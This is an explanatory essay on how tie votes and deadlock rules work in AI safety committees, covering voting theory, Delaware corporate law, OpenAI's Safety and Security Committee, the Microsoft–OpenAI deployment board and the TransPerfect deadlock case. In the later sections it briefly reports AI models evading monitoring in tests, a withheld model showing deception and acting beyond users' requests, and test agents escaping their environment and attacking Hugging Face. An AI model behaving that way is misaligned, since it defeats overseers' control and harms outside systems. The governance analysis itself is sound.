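# Tie votes and deadlock rules in AI safety committees

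## What a tied vote decides

An AI safety committee reviews a company's new AI models and can hold back the ones it judges unsafe. OpenAI's committee had four members in November 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that it had the authority to halt a release. Like any voting body, such a committee can tie, with equal numbers voting for and against a motion, or proposal. A tie is one form of deadlock, which is any failure to reach the votes a body's rules require. Company boards, joint ventures and public agencies have dealt with deadlock for far longer than AI companies have.

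When a tied vote defeats a motion, the outcome depends on what the company may do by default. Suppose four members have read the test results for a new model, and two think it is safe enough to release while two do not. If the company may release a model only when the committee votes for release, the chair puts the motion "approve the release". The motion fails 2–2, and the company cannot release the model. If the company may instead release any model unless the committee votes to stop it, the chair puts the motion "stop the release". That motion also fails 2–2, and the company releases the model.

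The two cases differ in their default outcome, which is what happens if the committee adopts no decision. Under an approval rule, release needs the committee's vote, so the model stays unreleased by default, whereas under a veto rule the model is released unless the committee votes to prevent it. A failed motion to stop the release does not count as approval under an approval rule, so the model still stays unreleased. The two rules lead to the same result on a vote of 3–1 or 4–0 and differ only when neither side has three votes.

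### More than half of what

A tied motion fails because it lacks a majority. Robert's Rules of Order's *Frequently Asked Questions*, based on the standard American manual of meeting procedure, defines a majority as more than half, and two votes out of four is exactly half. The manual's rules give way to any law or bylaw that provides otherwise.

In a committee, or a board meeting of up to about a dozen people, the chair votes along with everybody else. If a four-member committee ties 2–2, the chair has already voted and can't break the tie unless a special rule grants a second vote. The common belief that a chair votes only to break ties is roughly right for large assemblies, where the presiding officer normally stays out of a vote unless one more vote would change the result. The officer may then break a tie to carry the motion or create one to defeat it.

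Company law can change which group a majority is counted from. Delaware law governs a large share of American corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board acts by the vote of a majority of the directors present at a meeting that has a quorum, the number of members who must be present for a vote to count. Board committees follow the same rule, with a quorum of more than half of the members then serving. A company can set the quorum as low as a third. It can also require more votes than a majority of those present, but the section does not provide an option to require fewer.

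The effect of abstaining, or being present but not voting, depends on whether the rules require a majority of the votes cast or of the members present. Under Robert's Rules an abstention ordinarily has no effect, because only votes cast count. Where the rules require a majority of the members present, as Delaware's do, it has the same effect as a "no". If four members are present and two vote for a motion, one votes against and one abstains, the motion passes 2–1 under Robert's Rules but fails under Delaware's, which require three votes in favor. The abstention then helps to block the model if the motion was to approve its release, or to launch it if the motion was to stop the release. Under a members-present rule, a member who abstains because they are unsure about a model has in effect voted for whatever happens by default.

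Leaving the room has a different effect from abstaining. If the fourth member leaves before the vote, the remaining three are still a quorum of the four-member committee, and two votes are now enough to pass the motion. Some bodies remove this difference by requiring a majority of the entire membership, so that absence and abstention both count against the motion. The table applies the three ways of counting to a committee of five with a quorum of three.

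| Vote on the motion | Majority of votes cast | Majority of members present | Majority of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for, 1 against, 2 absent | passes | passes | fails |
| 2 for, 1 against, 1 abstaining, 1 absent | passes | fails | fails |
| 2 for, 2 against, 1 absent | fails | fails | fails |

A split committee also cannot avoid the required vote count by polling its members by email, because Delaware law by default lets a board or committee act without a meeting only if every member consents.

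### Why an even committee needs a special rule

No way of counting votes can settle a 2–2 tie in a committee of four without favouring somebody. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) proves this for two voters in a few lines, and the proof carries over to four.

A rule should have three properties, which voting theorists call anonymity, neutrality and resoluteness. An anonymous rule treats the members alike, so the result depends only on how many people voted each way, not on who they were. A neutral rule treats the options alike, so if every member switched sides, the result would switch too. A resolute rule always decides, so every possible vote leads to either "release" or "hold". *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives the formal definitions.

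Suppose Ana and Ben vote for release, Carla and Dev vote to hold, and the result under the rule is "release". Now suppose the two pairs exchange votes. The count is still two against two, so if only the count matters, the result must still be "release". But every member has switched sides, so if the rule treats the options alike, the result must now be "hold". These results contradict each other, and starting from "hold" leads to the same contradiction. The argument applies to any committee with an even number of members, since any such committee can divide into equal halves.

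Kenneth May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that simple majority is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions. Hansen (2009), in slides of the same title, lists them: equal treatment of members, equal treatment of options, a definite result for every vote, and responsiveness, meaning that an option that is winning or tied wins outright if it gains any support. These conditions are consistent only because May counted a tie as a definite result. That works mathematically, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to release a model, because at any given moment the model is either released or not.

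The problem does not arise when the number of voters is odd and all of them vote. Grossi gives the version of May's theorem for this case, by which majority voting has all three properties and is the only rule with them that never makes a winning option lose because it gained a vote.

*Breaking ties in collective decision making* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2017) restates and extends a general condition that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1983. A fair and decisive rule exists only if the size of the committee shares no factor other than 1 with the product of the whole numbers from 1 up to the number of options. For two options the product is 2, so the committee must be odd. For three options it is 6, so an odd number is no longer enough. A committee choosing between "release", "release with restrictions" and "hold" can find such a rule if it has five or seven members, but not if it has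 three or nine. Three members, for example, can rank the options so that each comes first once, second once and last once, and then nothing in the votes distinguishes one option from another. Chairs often add a compromise option to avoid a deadlock, but adding a third option can cause one in a committee of three or nine.

The proof's requirement that members be treated equally may be too strong. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2021) studies a weaker version in which all members have the same role, as voters do in districts of equal size, even though exchanging two particular votes might change the result. It cites Isbell's 1960 finding that, under this version, fair and decisive rules exist for some even numbers of members but not others. None exists for four. Four members with the same role can always be split into two pairs so that the result stays the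 same when the partners in both pairs swap votes. If each pair is divided, swapping reverses all four votes without changing the result, which again contradicts the requirement that reversing every vote must reverse the result.

### What each remedy gives up

A committee that can tie has to give up one of the three properties, and the usual remedies differ in which one they sacrifice.

A casting vote, an extra vote that the chair uses only to break a tie, makes the members unequal. In a committee of four, the side with the chair needs two votes and the other side needs three. This transfers power to the chair, though about as little as the proof permits. *The majority rule with a chairman* (Quesada, 2013) gives seven conditions that are satisfied only by plain majority voting and by majority voting with a chairman who can always break ties. A Delaware company can give a director extra voting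 power in its certificate of incorporation, the founding charter, and that power also applies in committees unless the company's documents provide otherwise. The rule needs careful drafting, because a chair's vote that always counts double, unlike a casting vote, can change results that weren't tied. In a committee of three, it turns a 2–1 defeat for the chair into a 2–2 tie.

A fixed default gives up equal treatment of the options. Under an approval rule, a committee of four needs three votes to release a model and two to hold it. A veto rule reverses these numbers. The ordinary rule that a tied motion fails is also a fixed default. A supermajority rule, which requires a larger share of votes than a simple majority, can favour the default further. With four members voting, a two-thirds requirement changes nothing because a simple majority already takes three votes. With five, it raises the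 threshold from three votes to four, so a 3–2 vote in favour fails, just as a tie would.

A safety committee may want its tie rule to favor one option, though most of voting theory counts this as a flaw. Releasing a dangerous model and delaying a harmless one are not equally serious mistakes, and the people who write the rules can decide in advance which they would rather risk. The drawback is that half of the committee can then bring about the default outcome for any reason, including a bad one. A casting vote avoids that, but it leaves one person to decide which mistake to risk, case by case and perhaps with a launch date approaching.

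Escalation passes the question to somebody else, such as the full board or an outside arbitrator. It keeps the committee's members equal and favours neither option, but it leaves the matter undecided for now. During the wait, escalation works like an approval rule if the model stays in the laboratory, and like a veto rule if the launch goes ahead. If outsiders can download and keep the model, launching before the board meets may leave the board with little to decide. The higher body can also tie, which is a good reason for an escalation rule to name a final default outcome.

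A coin toss would escape the proof, which covers only rules under which the votes alone fix the result. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) shows that the difficulty is general. In elections, chess tournaments and football leagues, when nothing in the record distinguishes two tied candidates, a rule that must separate them has to use something from outside the record, such as a draw by lot or an order fixed beforehand. Feys notes that a suitable lottery restores equal treatment, in the sense that everyone's chances depend only on their position in the record. In a safety committee, however, a coin toss would also release half of all the models on which the members were evenly divided, regardless of what the tests had found.

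### How odd committees come to tie

The simplest precaution is to appoint an odd number of members, but this works only if all of them vote. *Tie Vote Fails*, by the Association of Alaska School Boards (AASB), describes a board of five in which one member abstains because of a conflict of interest and the others split 2–2. The motion fails. It would also fail under the association's model bylaws, which require a majority of the whole membership, in this case three votes. Auerbach (2021), a lawyer writing about the boards of associations, lists absence, vacancy and conflict of interest as the causes of such ties and considers a tie likely when the issue is divisive. For scale, four members who each voted by tossing a coin would tie three times in eight.

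Recusal, a member's withdrawal from a decision over a conflict of interest, is the most likely of these causes to provoke an argument. It can create a tie in a committee of five and break one in a committee of four. If four members are split 2–2 and one withdraws, the other side wins 2–1, so a dispute about whether a member's shareholding is a conflict may really be about the model. Under Robert's Rules, a member with a direct personal or financial interest that the others do not share should not vote, but nobody can force that member to abstain. A company that wants compulsory recusal has to write it into its own rules.

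It also matters whether a member who withdraws from a vote stays in the room. Delaware allows a company to count directors towards the quorum when a board or committee authorises a transaction in which they have an interest. But on the plain words of § 141, a member who stays to keep up the quorum is still one of the members present, so in a committee of four the other three must agree unanimously. If the member leaves, two votes out of three are enough, but all three remaining members must stay to keep the quorum of three. Under an approval rule, a member about to lose 2–1 could therefore keep a model unreleased by walking out.

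Vacancies can prevent a board from acting even when no one disagrees. The quorum of a Delaware board depends on its total number of seats, filled or not. The Delaware Court of Chancery case *Applied Energetics v. Farley* concerned the only remaining director on a three-seat board, who had issued himself 25 million shares and awarded himself a salary. He could not validly do either, because one director out of three is not a quorum. Vacancies are less of a problem for committees, because their quorum depends only on the number of members then serving.

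Delaware also lets a company replace a missing committee member for a single meeting. The board can name alternates in advance, or the bylaws can let the members who are present and not disqualified appoint another director as a stand-in, even without a quorum. That appointment must be unanimous, and four members who expect to split 2–2 over a model may struggle to agree on a stand-in because they know that person's vote will decide the matter.

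## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee started as an advisory body, so a tie within it could not have decided anything. OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May 2024 that the committee would make recommendations to the full board of directors, the first within 90 days. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five of the company's technical and policy staff were also members. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the sixth director on the committee in August, when he joined OpenAI's board.

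In September 2024 the board gave the committee powers of its own. Kolter became chair, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, and Altman, Taylor and the company's staff left, leaving four members. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes one power that resembles a veto rule and another that resembles an approval rule. The committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It would also approve the tests and criteria OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is ready to launch.

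The committee still had four members in November 2025, when O'Brien interviewed Kolter for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Until 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and a 15% risk within three. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. With him as a member, the committee could easily divide over a launch.

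His arrival brings the committee to five members, assuming that none of the earlier four has left and that neither David Vélez nor Robin Vince, who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, has taken a seat on it.

Christiano counts as a full voting member, so a recusal promise in a footnote to the announcement does not bring the number of voters back to four. The footnote commits him to "recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations", but the same sentence ties this promise to his work as a Senior Technical Advisor. That is his title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government agency that tests AI models, so he is withdrawing from the agency's work on OpenAI. If the promise applied to the committee, it would bar him from everything he had just joined the committee to do, and his own statement mentions no such limit.

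The committee had four members, so its votes could tie, from September 2024 until Christiano joined almost two years later. During that time, OpenAI launched what was then its most capable model. With five members, the committee cannot tie if all of them vote.

### An approval right and a power to halt

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the nonprofit, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

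The California Attorney General (2025) recorded these commitments in a memorandum of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI also signed. Two of its paragraphs have opposite implications for a tied vote.

In paragraph 9, OpenAI promised that the company and the nonprofit would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. If launching a model is such an action, this is an approval rule, so a 2–2 vote blocks the launch.

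Paragraph 11 concerns the committee's authority to require mitigation measures (steps to reduce a risk), up to and including a halt to the release. The committee may use this authority even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the launch. Taken alone, this is a veto rule, so a 2–2 vote on a halt lets the launch go ahead. Likewise, if two members want the company to add stronger monitoring before the launch and two do not, the model is released without it.

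The table shows how the two paragraphs apply to committees of four and five members. It uses Delaware's members-present rule to count votes, which applies to a Delaware nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation unless its own documents provide otherwise.

| Members' views on a release | Release needs approval (paragraph 9) | Committee can only halt (paragraph 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 members: 2 in favour, 2 against | held | released |
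| 5 members: 3 in favour, 2 against | released | released |
| 5 members: 2 in favour, 3 against | held | held |
| 5 members: 2 in favour, 2 against, 1 absent | held | released |
| 5 members: 2 in favour, 1 against, 2 abstaining | held | released |
| 5 members: 1 in favour, 2 against, 2 abstaining | held | released |

A fifth member solves the problem only when all five members attend and vote for or against the launch. In the last row, two members oppose the launch and one supports it, but paragraph 11 still allows the model to be released because two votes are not a majority of five.

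The paragraphs do not contradict each other. If both apply to a launch, the approval rule settles a tie. The committee could still use its power to halt after approving a model, if it learned something alarming and wanted to order the company to withdraw it. A tie on that motion would leave the model in use. The outcome of a tied launch vote therefore depends on whether the approval right in paragraph 9 covers individual launches.

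The right arguably covers model releases, since it applies to "PBC actions" (actions of the public benefit corporation) and the paragraph refers to both the development and the deployment of models. TechCrunch described the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, in a report that Сизов (2026) republished in Ukrainian as *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

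The case against starts from the same paragraph, which says the committee oversees "safety and security processes and practices", a phrase that fits a testing framework better than a launch. The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the reorganisation. Under that practice, as OpenAI described it in 2024, the committee approved the framework and could delay releases. The word "effective" is also ambiguous. It may mean an approval right with real force, or an arrangement that amounts to an approval right, as a power to stop any launch arguably does.

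OpenAI's internal rules also read more like a veto. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles severe risks, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to launch. The committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. If the vote to reverse it is tied, the decision stands. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the reorganisation, points out that this version predates the agreements with the attorneys general and does not reflect them. Yet in May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new laws in California and the European Union, still referred readers to that version for the details of how OpenAI approves deployments.

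The newer framework has its own default, under which OpenAI does not deploy a model until the risk remaining after safeguards is at an acceptable level. This would settle a tie if the committee's members agreed on how large the risk was, but a committee that splits over a launch is usually split over the size of the risk.

The published evidence narrowly favours a veto for individual launches, mainly because paragraph 9 defines the approval right by reference to earlier practice. One clear sentence in the contract could overturn that conclusion. Delaware's agreement does little to settle the question. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the power to halt a release but no approval right. However, it is only a summary, and Not For Private Gain cites the full Delaware statement as a source for both.

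### The missing documents

The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a "Unanimous Written Consent" dated 15 September 2024. OpenAI has not released the document, though Not For Private Gain has asked it to. The company also has not published the contract promised in paragraph 9. The California Attorney General is entitled to a copy of the contract and any material amendment, but Not For Private Gain says the public does not know what the contract contains or whether it is still in force.

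A tie rule could be in either document or in the nonprofit's bylaws. The memorandum has no tie rule, sets no quorum or voting threshold for the committee, and gives Kolter no casting vote. If the other documents don't cover these points either, each member has one vote and a tied motion fails.

OpenAI's memorandum with the state does contain a simple deadlock clause elsewhere. In paragraph 13, the company promises to supply the nonprofit with staff, technology and other support. If the two cannot agree on how much the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. There is no public equivalent for a dispute over whether to release a dangerous model.

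A split committee might refer the decision to the nonprofit's full board, since OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the committee would oversee launches "along with" it. All of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board. One of them is Altman, whose departure from the committee in 2024 was supposed to make it more independent. Referring the decision there would give him a vote again unless he recused himself. Under paragraph 8, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. But that rule governs their reasons, which are hard for an outsider to check, and it provides no way to resolve disagreements about what the mission requires.

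The nonprofit would probably have to notify California before changing an approval right into a veto, because Paragraph 11 requires advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It is less clear whether giving the chair a casting vote would count as a material change, since this would change only how many members it takes to use the committee's powers, not the powers themselves.

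### Two requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He answered a similar question under oath on 12 May 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and alleged that the company and Altman had abandoned its charitable purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) recorded a verdict for OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

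His testimony shows that the committee does more than receive briefings, but he did not say which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or whether the members voted. The word "requested" fits a veto a little better than an approval rule, under which the committee could have withheld its approval, but he was speaking from memory and may not have had that distinction in mind. The company complied each time, so nobody knows what would happen if it refused.

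Informal delays may matter more than formal ones when a committee is divided. A member does not need a majority to ask for more test results before the final review, at least while the company is willing to wait. Two of four members, too few to win a vote to halt a launch, might therefore postpone it for some time by asking questions. That would considerably soften the majority requirement for a veto, although a company with a fixed launch date could stop answering.

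OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Given suitable tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems without human direction. OpenAI reported stronger safeguards and better behaviour than in the previous model, but also that Astra sometimes succeeded in tests where researchers instructed it to escape monitoring. A decision about releasing such a model could plausibly split four well-informed people 2–2.

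The overview does not describe the committee's part in the launch of Astra. Christiano had not yet joined, so the committee presumably had four members. If the release needed their approval and all four took part, at least three must have voted for it. If the committee could only halt the launch, two members might have wanted to stop it and failed. The release is consistent with both possibilities, so an outsider who doesn't know the rule cannot infer even roughly how much support Astra had.

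On 28 September, however, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back with them. Jain described the underlying difficulty as a trade-off, contrasting a model that stays within the scope of its task with one that gives up too easily when it meets an obstacle (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

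An OpenAI employee gave the public explanation for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributes the decision to OpenAI. The committee may have pressed for the decision, or managers may have made it before the committee had anything to vote on, in which case the voting rule never applied. An approval right and a power to halt both limit the company's freedom to launch, but neither forces it to launch a model that its own staff would rather hold back. The present evidence does not justify counting GPT-6.1 Astra as a third use of the committee's power.

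### Decisions that never reach a vote

Not For Private Gain's main criticism concerns harm that occurred without any launch. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired the server, then resumed the tests on 7 July.

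Those were all decisions about safety, but none was a decision to release a model. A committee that votes only on launches would not have voted on any of them, so its rule on ties would not have mattered. The approval right in paragraph 9 could be broader, because it refers to developing models as well as deploying them, but OpenAI has not explained what it means by "safety and security". The campaign does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of its investigation into the attack.

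The campaign also doubts that the committee can do its job. All its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have dedicated staff. During the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about safety researchers, so his statement is weaker evidence of neglect than the campaign suggests. The concern about staff is more serious, and it is relevant to tie votes. A member who lacks the time or help to understand test results may abstain, and under Delaware's ordinary rule an abstention supports the default outcome.

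The people behind the campaign come from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and regard the reorganisation as a major loss for the public. They nevertheless rate OpenAI as compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. When the agreements were new, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

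OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The campaign objected that no such director existed, and OpenAI addressed the complaint within weeks. Christiano appears to meet the requirement, since he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The Foundation presented his appointment as part of the structure it had agreed with the two states, and described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. The company did not answer TechCrunch's question about what Kolter thought of its approach to safety after the incidents.

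With Christiano on the committee, three of its five members sit on both boards and two sit only on the nonprofit's. If the members split along that line, the three would win under either rule. To hold a model back, the two would need one more vote or, under an approval rule, the absence of one of the three, which would leave a 2–2 tie.

### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI already had experience of a release committee that others could bypass. Microsoft, its largest commercial partner, uses OpenAI's models in its own products. Because a model can reach the public through either company, the two share a Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described the board in October 2023, in a statement of its AI safety policies prepared for an international summit in Britain. The companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021. They had agreed that the board would review any model above certain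 levels of capability before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model the board had reviewed.

The statement did not name the board's members or explain how they voted. If each company held half the votes, any disagreement between them would have produced a tie. If launches needed the board's approval, either company could then have blocked the other's models. This would give a safety board a strong bias towards caution, provided that both companies brought their launches to it.

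In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the joint board's approval first. Microsoft initially denied that the test had used GPT-4 and later confirmed that it had.

Rosie Campbell, whom Piedmont Exedra identifies as a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the board in the Musk trial. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model in question had presented a huge risk. She objected that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety procedures that people reliably followed.

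Approval rules make "no release" the default, but they assume that the parties will not release a model without permission. In the Indian test, Microsoft had the model and the servers to run it on, so it could put the model in front of users without a vote. Even the most cautious tie rule could not have blocked this, because the board had no motion to approve, reject or tie on.

An approval rule therefore needs a means of enforcement. The engineers who run the servers could refuse to make a model available until they receive a record of the committee's decision. A contract could let one partner cut off the other's access after an unapproved launch, although some users would already have the model by then. The approval right in California's memorandum relies on a contract between the nonprofit and OpenAI's own company. Microsoft is not a party to that contract, and the memorandum has no rule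 for a launch by a partner.

A company can also avoid a vote by deciding that a model does not need one. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that Altman had told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this. She later testified in the Musk case about being told that a model did not need the board's review. Hagey also described an earlier meeting at which Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one.

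Whatever their cause, these episodes show that whoever decides which launches require a vote can matter more than the committee's chair. If managers decide, they can keep a divisive model away from the committee. A company also needs a default rule for which releases the committee reviews. It could send every new model to the committee unless the committee had voted to exempt that kind of release, so a tied vote on an exemption would mean the review went ahead. The joint board's thresholds seem to have been meant as an automatic trigger, but people could still disagree about whether an improved version of an existing model had crossed one.

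### What other developers publish

Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025 that identify who decides whether a powerful model is safe enough to deploy. None specifies a number of votes or a procedure for a tie, although their wording suggests a default.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether the company's safeguards were sufficient. Xia's proof was written for groups of two, the smallest that can tie. The policy had no rule for a disagreement between the two officials, but it required both to find the safeguards sufficient, so a disagreement would presumably have kept the model back. However, the officer works for the company the chief executive runs, and a subordinate's refusal is harder to sustain than a fellow director's.

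Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a clearer approval rule. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack, the company prepares a safety case, a written argument that its safeguards are adequate. General deployment requires the appropriate governance body to accept that argument, and an evenly split body has not accepted it. The framework does not specify how the body votes, or whether it votes at all instead of discussing the matter until its chair announces a conclusion.

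Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to accept a recommendation to deploy a model. OpenAI's later document has the same title. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, assigns the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release. At both companies, a model is not approved if no decision is made.

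On paper, all four lean towards holding a model back when the people responsible disagree. But those people are mostly executives in a hierarchy, so a lasting 2–2 split is less likely than it would be among directors. Unless the framework forbids it, the chief executive can overrule a divided team, enlarge it or replace it. The members of OpenAI's committee have less reason to give way, because they are directors of a separate nonprofit, which must notify a state official before any material change to their authority.

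## TransPerfect, a company split in half with no deadlock clause

If OpenAI's unpublished documents have no rule for a lasting tie, its nonprofit can rely only on Delaware's general law. *In re Shawe & Elting LLC* (Bouchard, 2015) describes a company in that position. As chancellor, Bouchard headed the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over how companies are run. Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded TransPerfect, a translation business, in 1992, in a dormitory room they shared at business school. They became engaged in 1996 and Elting broke it off the next year, but the business kept growing. In 2014 it had more than 3,500 employees, revenue of $471 million, net income of about $80 million and no debt.

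Elting owned 50 of the company's 100 shares and Shawe owned 49. His mother, Shirley Shawe, owned the last one, which let the company claim the benefits of being majority women-owned. Shawe treated that share as his own, so in practice he and Elting were equal owners. They were also joint chief executives and the only directors. The bylaws called for a third director, but that seat had been empty since a reorganisation in 2007, and neither owner could fill it without the other's agreement. They had no buy-out clause either, although their accountant sent them a draft in April 2012.

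By Shawe's account, he and Elting had long needed each other's consent only for large matters such as dividends and mergers, and each ran a set of divisions alone. Around December 2012, Elting began to insist that both of them approve routine decisions too. Either could then block a pay rise or a new hire in the other's half of the business.

### Who gained from doing nothing

When the two disagreed, things usually stayed as they were. The table sets out the main disputes and which owner inaction suited.

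| Disputed matter | What happened without agreement | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Regular payments of profit to the owners | The company kept the money | Shawe, who used his consent as leverage |
| Buying other companies | No new purchases after late 2013 | Elting, who did not want to invest more alongside Shawe |
| Yearly settlement of the owners' expenses | None from January 2014 | Mostly Shawe, who had usually owed Elting money |
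| An outside audit | The accounts stayed unaudited | Shawe, who opposed one |
| Dismissing the accountants and four senior managers | They stayed | Shawe, whose side Elting thought they took |
| A new head of human resources and a new publicity firm | Both places stayed empty | Neither |
| A buy-out of Elting | She remained an owner | Shawe |

Shawe benefited more from the deadlock, mainly because Elting wanted more changes. Elting's salary was $375,000, and in 2014 she received under $1.2 million in profit beyond what covered her taxes, less than 1.5% of the company's net profits. She could not take the rest of her wealth out of the business without Shawe's agreement. Her clearest success hurt the company, since acquired businesses supplied between 16.5% and 20% of its revenue from 2009 to 2014.

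Elting and Shawe could each tolerate inaction on some decisions, so each could withhold consent on those to win concessions on others. In November 2012 Elting asked for a $10 million payment to the owners and Shawe refused. The next day she dismissed a proposed acquisition that the head of sales favoured, then threatened to stop paying the lawyers in a patent case Shawe cared about. Shawe called the practice "mutual hostaging". In February 2013 he told a colleague that he would "create constant pain" until Elting gave up joint approval of small decisions. That August they signed a one-page compromise that gave up joint approval within their own divisions in return for regular payments of an unspecified amount, but they promptly ignored it.

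Shawe also got around the default. In 2014 he hired about ten people for departments the two managed jointly by giving each of them two offer letters, one of which falsely placed them in a division of his own. Like Microsoft when it tested GPT-4 in India without approval, he had the practical means to go ahead without the required vote.

### What section 226 requires

Under section 226 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, any stockholder may ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, a person who takes on powers over the company under the court's supervision. The section has two tests for deadlock, and an applicant needs to meet only one. (A separate ground covers companies that have abandoned their business.)

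A company meets the test for shareholder deadlock when its shareholders, at a meeting to elect directors, are so divided that they fail to replace directors whose terms have expired. The applicant does not have to prove harm. TransPerfect had not held such a meeting since its 2007 reorganisation, so Elting sued to force one. In December 2014 the three owners agreed to proceed as if they had met and failed to elect anybody, which satisfied the test.

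The test for director deadlock has three parts:

1. The directors are so divided over managing the company that the board cannot get the votes it needs to act.
2. Because of that division, the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury.
3. The stockholders cannot end the division themselves.

An injury is irreparable if a later payment of money could not adequately make up for it. Shawe argued that a company this profitable had not suffered one. Bouchard found this a closer question than whether the company was deadlocked, but he ruled for Elting, citing damage to reputation, customer relationships and staff morale. The evidence on morale was strong, partly because some of it came from Shawe's own allies, but the evidence on customers was more mixed. Bouchard found that Elting had probably prompted Goldman Sachs and Bank of America to ask for audited accounts, and Goldman Sachs signed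 a new contract with the company soon after the trial. He declined to reopen the record to admit that contract and said it would not have changed his conclusion.

Even when an applicant meets a test, the court may refuse to appoint anyone. If it does appoint a custodian, that person's normal job is to keep the business going, not to liquidate it or distribute its assets. The exception is "when the Court shall otherwise order", and much of the later argument was about that wording.

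### A sale or a third director

Bouchard considered three options. If he did nothing, Elting could leave only by selling her half, and he doubted that anyone would pay a fair price to become Shawe's partner. If he appointed a custodian to break ties, the court might have to supervise the company for decades, since both owners were fairly young. On 13 August 2015, he ordered a sale, which he called a last resort. He chose Robert Pincus, a lawyer who had already tried to mediate between the owners, as custodian. Until the sale, Pincus would also serve as a third director and vote on significant matters on which Elting and Shawe disagreed.

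In February 2016 Pincus proposed a modified auction led by the existing stockholders, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects the Imposition*. The Delaware Court of Chancery adopted the plan that summer with some changes. Elting supported the plan, but Shawe fought it, and the court later described his "aggressive campaign of collateral litigation" against Elting, her husband, her advisers and Pincus, among others.

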